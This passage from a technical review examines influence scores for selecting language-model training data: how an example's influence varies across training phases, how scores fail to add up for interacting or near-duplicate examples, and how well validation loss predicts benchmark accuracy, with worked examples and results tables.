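The negative values are mostly a product of how the test was set up. Four of the five intervals come after step 30,000, so moving toward the model's state at that step would mean undoing training. A fairer test would measure movement only toward states the model had not yet reached.

Moving closer to the final parameters is different from improving at a task. When Nishida and colleagues instead compared each example's gradient with the gradient of a validation loss, the results depended on the validation texts. Early in training, examples from the same subject as the validation set were overrepresented among the highest-scoring examples, especially when the subject was science. They were less overrepresented later. The shift from literature to science and technology did not appear consistently.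 Their main result is therefore evidence that different kinds of text drive the parameters at different times, but a developer can't use it to predict when validation-loss scores for science texts will rise.

### How much of an effect reaches the end

A score can also be right at its own checkpoint and still say little about the finished model. Wang and colleagues estimated how much the data from each part of a run still affected the validation loss at the end. Their main example was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large public text collection. They divided each batch's influence by its learning rate, so that the schedule itself would not create a pattern, and found three phases:

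- In the high-impact warmup phase, a brief period at the start when the loss falls rapidly, influence on the final model is exceptionally high.
- In the low-impact basin, from the early to the middle part of training, influence is much lower.
- In the gradual ascent, influence rises again, and the later the model sees an example, the more that example affects the final model.

They attribute the first phase to the size of the gradients. Gradients start large and shrink quickly, so the first examples cause big changes that later, smaller gradients only partly undo. They also followed fixed groups of examples from checkpoint to checkpoint and found that the earliest group's influence fell sharply but stayed above that of later groups.

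After the warmup, gradients are closer in size, and the number of remaining steps matters more. The influence of examples in the basin gradually fell below that of examples seen later. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from forgetting, because the decline is steepest when later data resemble the example. The model still has the knowledge, but the early example no longer makes a difference.

An experiment with GPT-2 shows how strong the decline can be. Wang and colleagues trained the model for three passes over a set of Wikipedia articles and used a copy of one training text, about a military video game, as the test text. At the end of the second and third passes, the training text was the most influential example for its own copy, as one would expect. At the end of the first pass, however, a text about the history of war ranked higher. The model had seen the identical text during the basin,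 and later training had reduced its influence.

Another experiment tested the phases by selecting data at different times. During selection periods, training used batches whose gradients matched those of a validation set, and the rest of the time it used random batches. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting throughout. Selecting only during the initial phase, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the full improvement.

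The selection experiment is important support because it doesn't depend on the influence estimates, which are least reliable for the earliest examples, where the result is most surprising. Errors have the most steps to build up for those examples, and the estimates use the SGD formula for a model trained with a different optimizer. But the experiment can't show that individual early examples have lasting effects, since a good start could help the model generally.

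The phases imply that an example that lowers the validation loss by 0.001 in one step may have almost no lasting effect if that step is in the basin, but may keep most of its effect if the step is near the end of training. Dividing the score by the learning rate doesn't correct for this, because the difference comes from the training that follows.

### Separating noise from drift

Scoring the samples more than once at a single checkpoint would show how much of the disagreement between checkpoints is noise. The repeats have to vary something that ought not to matter, because the one-step score has no random part except for small rounding differences, and running the same calculation again would give nearly identical results.

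The most relevant variable is the state of the model. A researcher could make several copies of the checkpoint, train each for a few dozen steps on different random batches, and score the same samples with every copy. Because the copies would have seen the same amount of data and would differ only by chance, progress in training could not explain any disagreement between their scores.

Xing and colleagues used the same validation problems at every checkpoint, so a sample that happens to suit those problems could score well every time. That would make scores look more stable. Scoring the samples separately on two random halves of the validation set would show how much the scores depend on the choice of problems.

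With repeats from several copies, a standard correction can separate the two causes. If the noise at different checkpoints is independent, then approximately

measured correlation = true correlation × √(repeat correlation at checkpoint 1 × repeat correlation at checkpoint 2)

Influence scores measured at 20 billion and 100 billion training tokens have a correlation of 0.26. If repeated measurements at each checkpoint had a correlation of 0.8, the true correlation between the checkpoints would be about 0.33, and most of the disagreement would come from drift. If repeated measurements had a correlation of only 0.3, the true correlation would be about 0.87, and most of the disagreement would come from noise.

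The published correlations make the second case unlikely. Scores at 80 and 100 billion tokens correlate at 0.69, so repeats at those checkpoints must agree about that well or better. If the noise is similar throughout the run, the true correlation between 20 and 100 billion tokens is at most 0.26/0.69, or about 0.38. Even if the noise is as uneven as the published values allow, with none at 40 and 80 billion tokens and a lot at 20 and 100 billion, the limit is about 0.67, so some of the drift is real.

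The same repeats would show why extreme scores seem to last. Suppose strongly harmful samples stayed harmful in 95% of repeats at one checkpoint and in 88% of comparisons across 80 billion tokens of training. Most of their effects would then have lasted. If samples with scores near zero kept their sign in 52% of cases both within a checkpoint and across checkpoints, noise would explain their inconsistency, and there would be no evidence that training had changed their effects.

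## Whether the scores of single examples add up

Even a perfectly accurate score that never changed during training would describe one example on its own, and developers choose examples by the million. Most methods that select data with influence scores bridge this gap by assuming additivity:

effect of a set = sum of the scores of its members

Assuming that scores add up makes selection easy, because the best thousand examples in a large corpus are then the thousand with the highest scores, and there is no need to compare an astronomical number of possible sets. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this shortcut ignores interactions between examples and counts near-duplicates more than once.

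### Two copies of one example

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, which starts at 0, and the loss is (w − 1)²/2 on both the training example and the validation set. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step on the example moves w to 0.5 and lowers the validation loss from 0.5 to 0.125, so the example's score is 0.375. An identical copy gets the same score. If the scores added up, training on both would lower the loss by 0.75, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and cannot go below 0. The second step moves w to 0.75, and the loss falls by 0.469 in total.

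The second copy therefore adds only 0.094. This is mostly because the validation loss gets flatter as w approaches 1, so the same movement reduces it less. The copy's gradient has also halved, so its step is shorter. If the second step had been as long as the first, w would have reached 1 and the total fall would have been 0.5.

SGD-influence, which multiplies an example's gradient by a factor (I − ηH) for every later step, covers the general case. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, split the product of these factors into the identity matrix I and a remainder R, so that the effect of example x becomes

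η g(V) · g(x) + η g(V) · R g(x)

For two later steps with Hessians H₁ and H₂, the remainder is

R = (I − ηH₂)(I − ηH₁) − I = −ηH₁ − ηH₂ + η²H₂H₁

Every term in R contains the Hessian of a later batch, so R describes how later examples change the contribution of x. The one-parameter model has one later step, with H = 1 and R = −0.5. The first term gives the first copy a contribution of 0.125, and the second term subtracts half of that.

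Interactions between training examples affect both terms. They affect the first because g(V) comes from the finished model, which depends on all the data, so Yu and colleagues aren't quite right to describe that term as the influence of x regardless of the other training data. The first copy had a one-step score of 0.375, but its first term is only 0.125, mainly because the validation gradient had shrunk to a quarter of its original size by the end of training.

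### Cancellation and amplification

A second formula makes it easier to see which examples interact. If two examples shift the parameters by d₁ and d₂, their joint effect is approximately

(fall in loss from d₁ alone) + (fall in loss from d₂ alone) − d₁ · H d₂

where H is now the Hessian of the validation loss. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive a correction of this form for influence functions. If the last product is positive, the examples do partly the same work and their joint effect is smaller than the sum, which is called cancellation. Two equal shifts of 0.5 in the one-parameter model give a product of 0.25, and 0.75 − 0.25 is the 0.5 found above.

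If the product is negative, the joint effect is larger than the sum, which is called amplification. Yu and colleagues give the example of a text that solves an equation using the greatest common divisor and another that defines the term. In a toy version, let a stand for knowledge of the definition and b for knowledge of the method, both starting at 0, with a validation loss of (1 − ab)²/2. A page that raises only a to 1 leaves the loss at 0.5, as does a page that raises only b to 1, but together they bring the loss to zero. Each page scores exactly zero, so a developer who ranks pages by score could easily discard both.

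Heo and colleagues show that, for a simple classifier with two categories, two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label but can complement each other if their labels differ, because together they show where the boundary between the categories lies.

They tested their correction by removing groups of examples and retraining, using six combinations of dataset and model, where the largest model was a small image network. The corrected estimates ranked the groups better than plain sums in all six. They also used the correction to choose instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B one example at a time, with a penalty for overlap with the examples already chosen. This beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. Ordinary influence-based selection did worse than random selection in the same setting, so using the scores without accounting for overlap can be worse than not using them.

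### Learning the interactions from pairs

Yu and colleagues' method, Group-MATES, extends MATES from single texts to pairs. It starts from a two-step version of the one-step score, which measures how much the loss on 128 reference texts falls after one training step on the first text of a pair and another on the second.

They measured this for 80,000 pairs and trained a small text-reading model to predict the results. The model gives each text a predicted score and each pair a similarity between −1 and 1, and combines them as

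predicted effect of a pair = score₁ + α × (1 − similarity/β) × score₂

where α and β are adjustable numbers that start at 1. At those values, a second text identical to the first counts for nothing, an unrelated one counts in full, and one with a similarity of −1 counts double.

Randomly paired web pages usually have little in common, so they provide few interactions to learn from. A further round of measurements therefore started with texts that had extreme predicted scores and paired them with the most and least similar texts available. This raised the correlation between predicted and measured effects by as much as 0.2.

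To build a large training set, Group-MATES adds up its predictions for pairs. It divides the corpus into 10,000 clusters and selects within each one separately. It still assumes additivity, but for pairs instead of single texts, so it misses any benefit that requires three texts together. It also captures cancellation much better than amplification, especially when the amplification is strong. That may be because the formula predicts amplification between texts with negative similarity, while a problem and the definition needed to solve it are often about the same subject.

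### How much the interactions matter

Yu and colleagues compared a set of training texts chosen for its joint effect with a set chosen by individual scores. The two selections diverged after about a hundred texts, which is less than one batch in their training runs. This doesn't show that selecting by individual scores works badly, since two different sets could be equally useful.

A short training experiment gives better evidence. It covered 100 steps at the end of pretraining, when the learning rate falls, and each method selected 20% of the available texts. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the text that most improves the set chosen so far. Over five splits of the data, it nearly doubled the gain in benchmark performance from selecting texts by their individual scores. Selection with the predicted pair effects gave performance about 6% higher than individual selection. This is a much smaller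 improvement than greedy selection's, but greedy selection takes far too much compute for a full run.

The full runs used DCLM, a standard test of data selection on web text that its developers have already filtered heavily. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, adjusted for guessing:

| Selection method | 412 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2136 | 0.2946 |
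| Classifier for educational value | 0.2182 | 0.2926 |
| MATES, individual scores | 0.2226 | 0.3029 |
| Quad, scores for clusters | 0.2236 | 0.2934 |
| Group-MATES | 0.2351 | 0.3069 |

Group-MATES did best at both sizes, but its lead over MATES fell from 0.0125 for the smaller model to 0.0040 for the larger one. Its gain over random selection was 2.4 times that of MATES for the smaller model and 1.5 times for the larger one. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect a bigger advantage in bigger models.

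Modeling interactions accounts for about three fifths of the smaller model's lead over MATES. When Yu and colleagues removed the similarity term, the score fell to 0.2274, which is still above the score for MATES, so the rest of the lead comes from other changes to the method. About three quarters of the lead comes from five symbolic tasks, such as completing sequences of brackets. Some of these tests are small, and Yu and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs, so the larger model's lead of 0.0040 could be due to chance.

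A later version, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, adds a model with about 3 billion parameters. It reports gains over random selection of 3.5% to 9.4%, slightly below the first version's 4.2% and 10.1%, and describes them as nearly double the gains from the best individual methods.

### Near-duplicates

Adding up the scores of single examples can overstate the benefit of adding duplicates and understate the harm of removing them. For a model that has seen neither copy of the example above, the separate scores add up to 0.75, but training on both copies lowers the loss by only 0.469. If the model has already trained on both, removing either copy alone raises the loss by 0.094. The two removals add up to 0.188, but removing both copies raises the loss by 0.469.

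In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the second kind of error in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their dataset had 1,000 ordinary question-answer pairs, plus 100 questions that each appeared five times, once with the true answer and four times with one token of the answer replaced at random. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the records. They defined a record's influence on itself as its average loss under models not trained on it, minus its average loss under models trained on it.

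| Measure | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the record on itself | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap between generated and true answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

BLEU measures how many strings of words two texts share, and identical texts score 1. The models reproduced the answers of records with near-duplicates far better, but those records had only about a third as much influence on themselves as the others. Their influence was lower because a model that had not trained on one version still had a 15 in 16 chance of having trained on at least one of the other four, so leaving out one version rarely removed the answer from the training data.

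Meeus and colleagues call the duplicated records nearly extractable. This description fits some records better than others, since the results varied a lot from record to record and the average of 0.363 is well short of verbatim copying. The effect also appears without artificial duplicates. In a public collection of small photographs, they found a picture whose influence on itself was 0.6680 and a nearly identical picture whose influence on the first was 0.6681.

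A low individual score may therefore mean only that the model can learn, or has already learned, the same thing from other examples, not that the content is unimportant. Someone who removes every low-scoring text in one pass could remove all five versions of an answer, each of which scored low because the other four were present. Scoring near-duplicates as a group avoids this, as does recomputing the scores after each round of removals. Likewise, low scores for texts about a dangerous subject would be weak evidence of whether removing all such text would change what the model knows.

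### When adding scores works well enough

Defenders of individual scores can reply that selecting examples only requires ranking them correctly. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) cites 2019 work in which summed influence ranked groups of examples much as retraining did, though the predicted effect sizes were badly wrong.

The linear datamodeling score, a common test of attribution methods, relies on the scores of single examples adding up. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, researchers train models on many random subsets, add up the scores of the examples in each subset, and compute the Spearman correlation between the sums and the models' actual outputs. The high correlations for *MAGIC* after random removals are the same kind of evidence that sums can work very well.

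Random subsets are an easy case, though. They contain similar proportions of near-duplicates, so double counting inflates their summed scores by similar amounts and barely changes their ranking. The examples in the top-scoring 1% of a corpus tend to resemble one another, so a method can do well on random subsets and still choose a redundant set.

Adding scores is more accurate when training steps are small. With a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5, adding the scores of the two copies overestimates their joint effect by 5% instead of 60%. But the error also depends on how far the whole set moves the model. At the smaller rate, the scores of 100 copies add up to a predicted drop in loss of 4.9, although the loss can't fall by more than 0.5.

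Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, give a bound on the error for a related quantity. They compare the average score of a group's members with the effect of the group as a whole, and show that for a step along the group's average gradient the two differ by at most

(β/2) × (learning rate)² × (average squared distance of the members' gradients from their mean)

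where β is the greatest curvature of the validation loss. The earlier example with gradients (0, 9) and (0, −7) reaches this limit. Its two scores averaged −0.90, a step on the mean gradient scored 0.38, and with a curvature of 4 and a learning rate of 0.1 the bound is 1.28, which is exactly the difference.

This bound is about examples averaged within one batch, while the idea that scores add up best for diverse examples is about successive steps, so the two are compatible even though the bound grows with the diversity of the gradients. The bound is zero for identical copies because averaging their gradients gives the same step as one copy alone, which makes the average score exactly right. With diverse gradients, the single-example steps overshoot, which causes an error within the batch. Copies cause errors when their effects are added up over successive steps. Diversity helps there, because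 examples that move the model in unrelated directions don't change each other's contributions.

Jiao and Xiong also tested the difference experimentally with synthetic text. They built groups whose members had nearly the same average score but came from anywhere between one and twenty topic clusters, and found that the measured group effects varied far more than the averages. They then trained models on groups chosen at random, by average individual score or by measured group effect. The pretraining runs used a 400-million-parameter model, and the others used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The table gives average benchmark accuracy in percent:

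| Training | Examples per group | Random | Individual scores | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5,120 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 32.0 |
| Pretraining | 10,240 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 128 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 35.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 512 | 34.0 | 34.2 | 35.2 |

Group effects gave the best average each time, but the experiment put individual scores at a disadvantage. Their averages were nearly equal in every group, so they gave almost no basis for choosing between groups and did about as well as chance. The table shows that group effects contain extra information, but it doesn't show how much individual scores would miss in an ordinary corpus. The largest pretraining gain is also fragile, because nearly all of the lead over individual scores in the first row comes from one reading test, SQuAD.

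The most useful result for a developer may be that the spread of gradients within a group helps show where individual scores are likely to fail. The spread had a correlation of about 0.6 with the size of the error. When Jiao and Xiong measured the group effect only for the 20% of groups with the widest spread, and used an individual estimate that took little compute for the others, they recovered 75% of the groups that were truly in the top tenth. When they measured a random 20% instead, they recovered only 20%.

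Individual scores do better on less contrived data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, ranked selecting pretraining data by measured one-step scores second among the methods it compared, behind a classifier for educational value that uses no influence scores. Jiao and Xiong also found that when a pool contained one rewritten version of each web page, taking the texts whose gradients best matched the validation gradient produced sets with high measured group effects. Two methods that account for interactions chose more varied sets with slightly lower effects. When the pool had fifty rewrites of each page, tripling the weight that the Group-MATES predictor gives to similarity improved benchmark results by 4.7%, as expected with so much repetition.

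In the pool with one version per page, adding up individual scores worked well for lowering the validation loss. But on tasks that required writing an answer, models trained on sets chosen this way did worse than models trained on the more varied sets.

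## Whether lower validation loss means better benchmark results

Jiao and Xiong's last result suggests that even accurate, lasting and additive scores could mislead a developer who wants a model that solves problems. Xing and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for a link between validation loss and benchmark results, having tracked both while training their code model.

### Validation sets made from benchmarks

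For each of their seven tasks, Xing and colleagues built a validation set from the benchmark's own problems. Four of the benchmarks come with reference solutions: MBPP (short Python exercises), DS-1000 (data science), CrossCodeEval (completing code that depends on other files) and Bird-SQL. For HumanEval, they used CodeLlama-34B's solutions to all but the most complex problems. They drew 200 problems at random from each larger benchmark.

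They then measured the loss on these solutions at all twenty checkpoints and computed its Spearman correlation with the benchmark results. They did the same for training loss and for the loss on held-out code. Positive numbers mean that lower loss goes with better results:

| Task | Share of benchmark in validation set | Validation loss | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | most | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
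| HumanEval, Java | most | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| HumanEval, C++ | most | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| MBPP | 40% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| DS-1000 | 20% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| CrossCodeEval | 8% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Bird-SQL | 13% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that validation loss is an efficient and reliable substitute for running the benchmarks.

The validation problems are also test problems, but this overlap probably doesn't explain the high correlations, since CrossCodeEval has the least overlap and the highest correlation. The overlap matters more when a developer uses the scores to choose training data. If the training pool contains a copy of a benchmark problem with its solution, a step on that file lowers the loss on the same problem. The file therefore gets a high score, and selecting by score favors leaked answers. Xing and colleagues warn about overfitting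 to benchmarks. A simple precaution is to remove copies of all the problems from the pool, then compute the scores on half of the problems and measure accuracy on the other half.

### A trend that every measure shares

In the table, training loss tracks accuracy almost as well as validation loss does, with an average correlation of 0.84 against 0.88. But training loss comes from randomly chosen code, which has no special connection to database queries or data science. Most of the correlation therefore seems to reflect loss and accuracy both improving as training goes on. If validation loss fell at every checkpoint, ranking the checkpoints by loss would put them in training order, and the number of tokens seen would predict accuracy equally well.

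The low correlations for held-out loss are harder to understand. If the model saw each file only once, training loss and held-out loss should behave similarly, because both measure performance on unfamiliar code from the same collection. Xing and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the difference is weak evidence that validation loss is better than general loss.

Eight invented models show how a shared trend can mislead. Four are checkpoints of one run. The others start from the last checkpoint and train for equally many further steps, each on different data:

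| Model | Validation loss | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 1.000 | 10.0 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.800 | 16.0 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 0.700 | 20.0 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.650 | 22.0 |
| Checkpoint 4, then data A | 0.642 | 22.3 |
| Checkpoint 4, then data B | 0.644 | 21.8 |
| Checkpoint 4, then data C | 0.646 | 22.5 |
| Checkpoint 4, then data D | 0.648 | 22.1 |

The correlation between lower loss and higher accuracy is 1 over the four checkpoints and 0.81 over all eight models. But it is zero among the four models that differ only in their data, which is the kind of comparison a developer makes when choosing data.

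The right test is to copy one checkpoint many times, train each copy for the same number of steps on a different set of examples, and correlate the drops in validation loss with the gains in benchmark accuracy. The sets have to be large because a single example rarely changes accuracy measurably. Even then, noise in the measured accuracy gains will lower the correlation. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true gains, a perfect proxy would reach a correlation of only about 0.45.

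### From a fall in loss to a solved problem

A loss change of 0.001 is about one standard deviation of the scores that Python files received on the Python version of HumanEval. If the loss on a 100-token reference solution falls by 0.001 per token, the log-probability of the whole solution rises by 0.1, making it about 1.1 times as likely (e^0.1). Solving one more HumanEval problem raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, but a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in accuracy.

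One reason is that the reference solution is only one of a vast number of correct programs. At a loss of 0.3 per token, a model would write that exact 100-token solution about once in ten trillion attempts, yet it might regularly solve the problem with other variable names or a different kind of loop. A fall of 0.1 per token, modest over a whole training run, makes the reference solution 22,000 times as likely, but the success rate can't rise by the same factor.

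A training example can improve a model's programs and still get a negative score. Suppose the reference solution to a problem uses a loop. The model writes a correct program with a loop 20% of the time and a correct one with a built-in function another 20%. After a training step on a file full of built-in functions, these shares become 10% and 40%, so the success rate rises from 40% to 50%. If the probability of the exact reference solution also halves, the loss on it rises by about 0.007 per token, and the file gets a score of −0.007 on this problem even though it made the model more likely to solve it.

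The opposite error can occur because loss is averaged over tokens, while a single wrong token can make a program fail. Say a 100-token program needs a less-than sign at one point, and the model gives that sign a probability of 0.6 and the wrong sign 0.4. A training step swaps these probabilities but lowers the loss on each of the other 99 tokens by 0.005. The loss rises by 0.405 on the sign and falls by a total of 0.495 on the other tokens, so the average loss falls by about 0.0009 per token. The score is positive, although the model now usually writes the wrong comparison.

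Accuracy usually won't change. If the model always writes its most probable token, its program changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. If a 100-token solution becomes 10% more probable and the gain is spread evenly across its tokens, a token's probability rises from 0.4000 to about 0.4004. That changes the program only if another token's probability was almost the same.

Of the seven tasks, only CrossCodeEval requires answers to match the reference exactly. That may explain its high correlation, but the Python version of HumanEval, which runs the programs, ties with it for the highest. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between validation loss and actual results, and call for more accurate ways to compute influence scores.

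### The case for loss

Accuracy misses small improvements and is usually noisier than loss. It also takes more compute, because the model has to generate whole programs instead of just processing the reference answers.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the signal and noise of each benchmark's usual metric, such as pass@1, with those of bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer in bits divided by the answer's length in bytes. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, divided by the group's mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's results over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean.

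They also tested whether small models rank training corpora in the same order as larger ones. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters agreed on which was better. Guessing would give 50%:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual metric | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Pairs in agreement, usual metric | Pairs in agreement, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
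| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| GSM8K (math) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

Bits per byte did especially well on code and math, where small models solve few problems and accuracy is mostly noise. This is a good reason to prefer loss for measuring the effect of one example. But the last column compares loss in a small model with loss in a larger one, so it shows that comparisons of data by loss are consistent across the two model sizes, not that the corpus with the lower loss also gives higher accuracy.

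*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found a similar difference in noise for models trained on the same text several times. Individual accuracies varied a lot between checkpoints, while bits per byte gave smoother curves. Where those curves had a clear minimum, it was at nearly the same batch size that minimized validation loss. This result is about choosing a batch size and may not apply to choosing data.

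### When the data change

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with equal pretraining loss have similar capabilities if they were trained on the same data, even if their sizes or architectures differ, but that equal loss no longer implies similar capabilities when the training data differ. They therefore recommend judging architectures by loss but do not extend this advice to datasets. Their argument relies partly on *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compared losses on pretraining text with losses on other datasets and tasks. The training data determined the relationship between these losses, while model size, tokenizer and architecture generally had little effect on it.

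This is a strong objection to using the checkpoint correlations as evidence about data. All twenty checkpoints come from one run on one random sample of code, where loss is expected to predict benchmark results, but selecting examples by score changes the data. The objection is weaker against influence scores based on loss on reference solutions, because that loss should track task performance more closely than loss on general text does.

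The best available test of that comes from *DataDecide*, for which Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at fourteen sizes and with three random seeds. Heineman and colleagues used models from the same collection. Models of the same size share an architecture and see the same number of tokens, so they differ mainly in their training corpus. Magnusson and colleagues asked whether the probability a small model gives to correct answers predicts which corpus leads to higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters.

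Lower validation loss went with better results on HumanEval and MBPP for about 80% of pairs of corpora. The small models' accuracy predicted these results hardly better than guessing. Getting 80% of pairs right corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of 0.6, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. That is clearly useful, but one pair in five is still wrong. Some of these errors are probably due to noise in the benchmark results, since the largest models' accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some corpora.

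Results on two math benchmarks are less encouraging. The probability of the correct answer barely predicted accuracy, although it predicted the same probability in the larger model for more than 80% of pairs. The corpora may have made correct answers more probable without improving the models' math, or models of this size may solve so few math problems that the accuracy ranking is mostly chance.

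The second result is that, for small models on ten multiple-choice tasks, the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, predicted the best corpus about as well as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much a model has seen of the task's subject. Validation loss can fall for the same reason, without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At compute budgets closer to that of the largest models, accuracy and measures that penalize probability on wrong answers tended to predict better. A score for code could similarly compare the loss on programs that pass the tests with the loss on programs that fail.

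The comparison is also easier than the one a developer faces when choosing between code files. Some of the 25 corpora include a lot of code, while others are filtered web pages or have had their code removed. Many pairs of corpora should therefore produce very different results on programming tasks, whereas two selections from a code collection might produce only slightly different ones.

For smaller changes to the training data, the evidence is mixed. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models on fresh text, repeated text and paraphrases, and found that improvements in validation loss carried over to benchmarks in all three settings. But the repeated and paraphrased texts came from the same documents as the fresh ones, so the experiment was close to holding the data fixed.

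Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also kept their source text fixed, at 75 million tokens, and varied how a 150-million-parameter model saw it. They replaced some input tokens at random, reversed half of the sequences, or sometimes made the model predict a token further ahead. The last column below leaves out COPA, a small test of cause and effect:

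| Training | Validation loss | Mean accuracy on five tasks, % | Mean without COPA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random tokens, reversal, further-ahead targets | 3.792 | 42.9 | 39.1 |
| Reversal, further-ahead targets | 3.824 | 42.1 | 38.9 |
| 15% random tokens | 3.826 | 42.5 | 39.7 |
| Further-ahead targets | 3.870 | 43.3 | 39.2 |
| 15% random tokens, reversal | 3.884 | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| 15% random tokens, further-ahead targets | 3.909 | 41.2 | 38.4 |
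| Reversal | 3.910 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
| Ordinary training | 4.000 | 41.0 | 38.7 |

All seven changes to ordinary training lowered the loss and raised mean accuracy on the five tasks. The Spearman correlation between lower loss and higher accuracy is 0.59 over the eight runs. Without ordinary training it is only 0.38, and seven runs are too few to distinguish that from zero. The most accurate model had only the fourth-lowest loss. But accuracy is a weak standard here, because without COPA one of the changed runs falls below ordinary training and the range of mean accuracies shrinks to little more than a point. Chen and colleagues reasonably treat the accuracies as supporting evidence and rank their methods by loss. Most of the loss differences in this table are also very large compared with influence scores. The median gap between neighboring rows is 0.025, about 25 times the standard deviation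 of the scores that Python files received on HumanEval.

Further training can also weaken the link. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, which controls how strongly an optimizer shrinks the parameters, then fine-tuned the models on reasoning tasks. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better results after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups of models, some models with lower loss did worse than others with higher loss. So a developer who plans to fine-tune a model can't fully rely on pretraining loss to predict the results, even when the data stay the same.

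### The choice of validation texts

Changing the validation set can reverse a conclusion about which training data is better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At a given validation loss, the models trained on RedPajama looked better when the loss was measured on C4, but those trained on C4 looked better when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. A plausible reason is that RedPajama contains more code, which lowers a model's loss on programs without helping it much with conversation.

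They also reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, it was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or got worse. Some of this irregularity came from the setup. For example, performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models with similar losses but did show one over a wider range. A real link between loss and accuracy can therefore go undetected when losses differ only slightly, and a single example changes loss by far less than any difference in that study.

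Influence scores for individual files depend just as heavily on the validation set. Xing and colleagues scored their 20,000 samples at the final checkpoint on all seven tasks and computed the Spearman correlations between tasks:

| Tasks compared | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|
| HumanEval in Python, Java and C++ | above 0.50 for each pair |
| Bird-SQL and the HumanEval variants | above 0.20 |
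| HumanEval in Python, MBPP, DS-1000 and CrossCodeEval | no notable correlation |
| DS-1000 and the three HumanEval variants | −0.11, −0.38 and −0.26 |

Sharing a programming language clearly isn't enough to make benchmarks agree, since the four in the third row all use Python. The HumanEval variants instead use the same problems. CodeLlama-34B also wrote all of their reference solutions, so their agreement may partly reflect that model's habits. A file that makes the code model write more like CodeLlama-34B would score well on all three.

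Noise in the scores could explain some of the correlations near zero, but not the correlation of −0.38 between one HumanEval variant and DS-1000 over 20,000 samples. If the scores are roughly normal, only about 37% of the samples in the better half for that variant are also in the better half for DS-1000, compared with 50% under random selection. A developer who used the HumanEval scores would therefore choose worse-than-average data for data science, at least as measured by loss. Averaging over the seven tasks doesn't resolve this conflict, and it gives HumanEval extra weight because HumanEval supplies three of the seven.

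The kinds of file that score well also change with the task. Xing and colleagues grouped the files by perplexity under their own model. For most tasks, files with low or high perplexity had better average scores than those in between. For DS-1000 the pattern was roughly reversed, and for MBPP scores rose steadily with perplexity. They also had GPT-4o rate each file's educational value. Average influence scores fell as the rating rose from 1 to 4, except for the Java version of HumanEval, where they rose. These differences were small compared with the spread among individual files.

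Yu and colleagues tested what the choice of validation set does to a model's actual results. They computed one-step scores for their 410-million-parameter model with four validation sets, used each set of scores to sample 20% of the available text, and trained the model on it for a short final stage. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, which they used in two formats. FLAN is a large and varied collection of instructions with answers. For ARC-Easy and FLAN, they took the validation texts from the training portions, which avoids scoring data on the test questions:

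| Validation set | ARC-Easy accuracy, % | BoolQ accuracy, % | Average of nine tasks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 42.2 | 59.1 | 45.9 |
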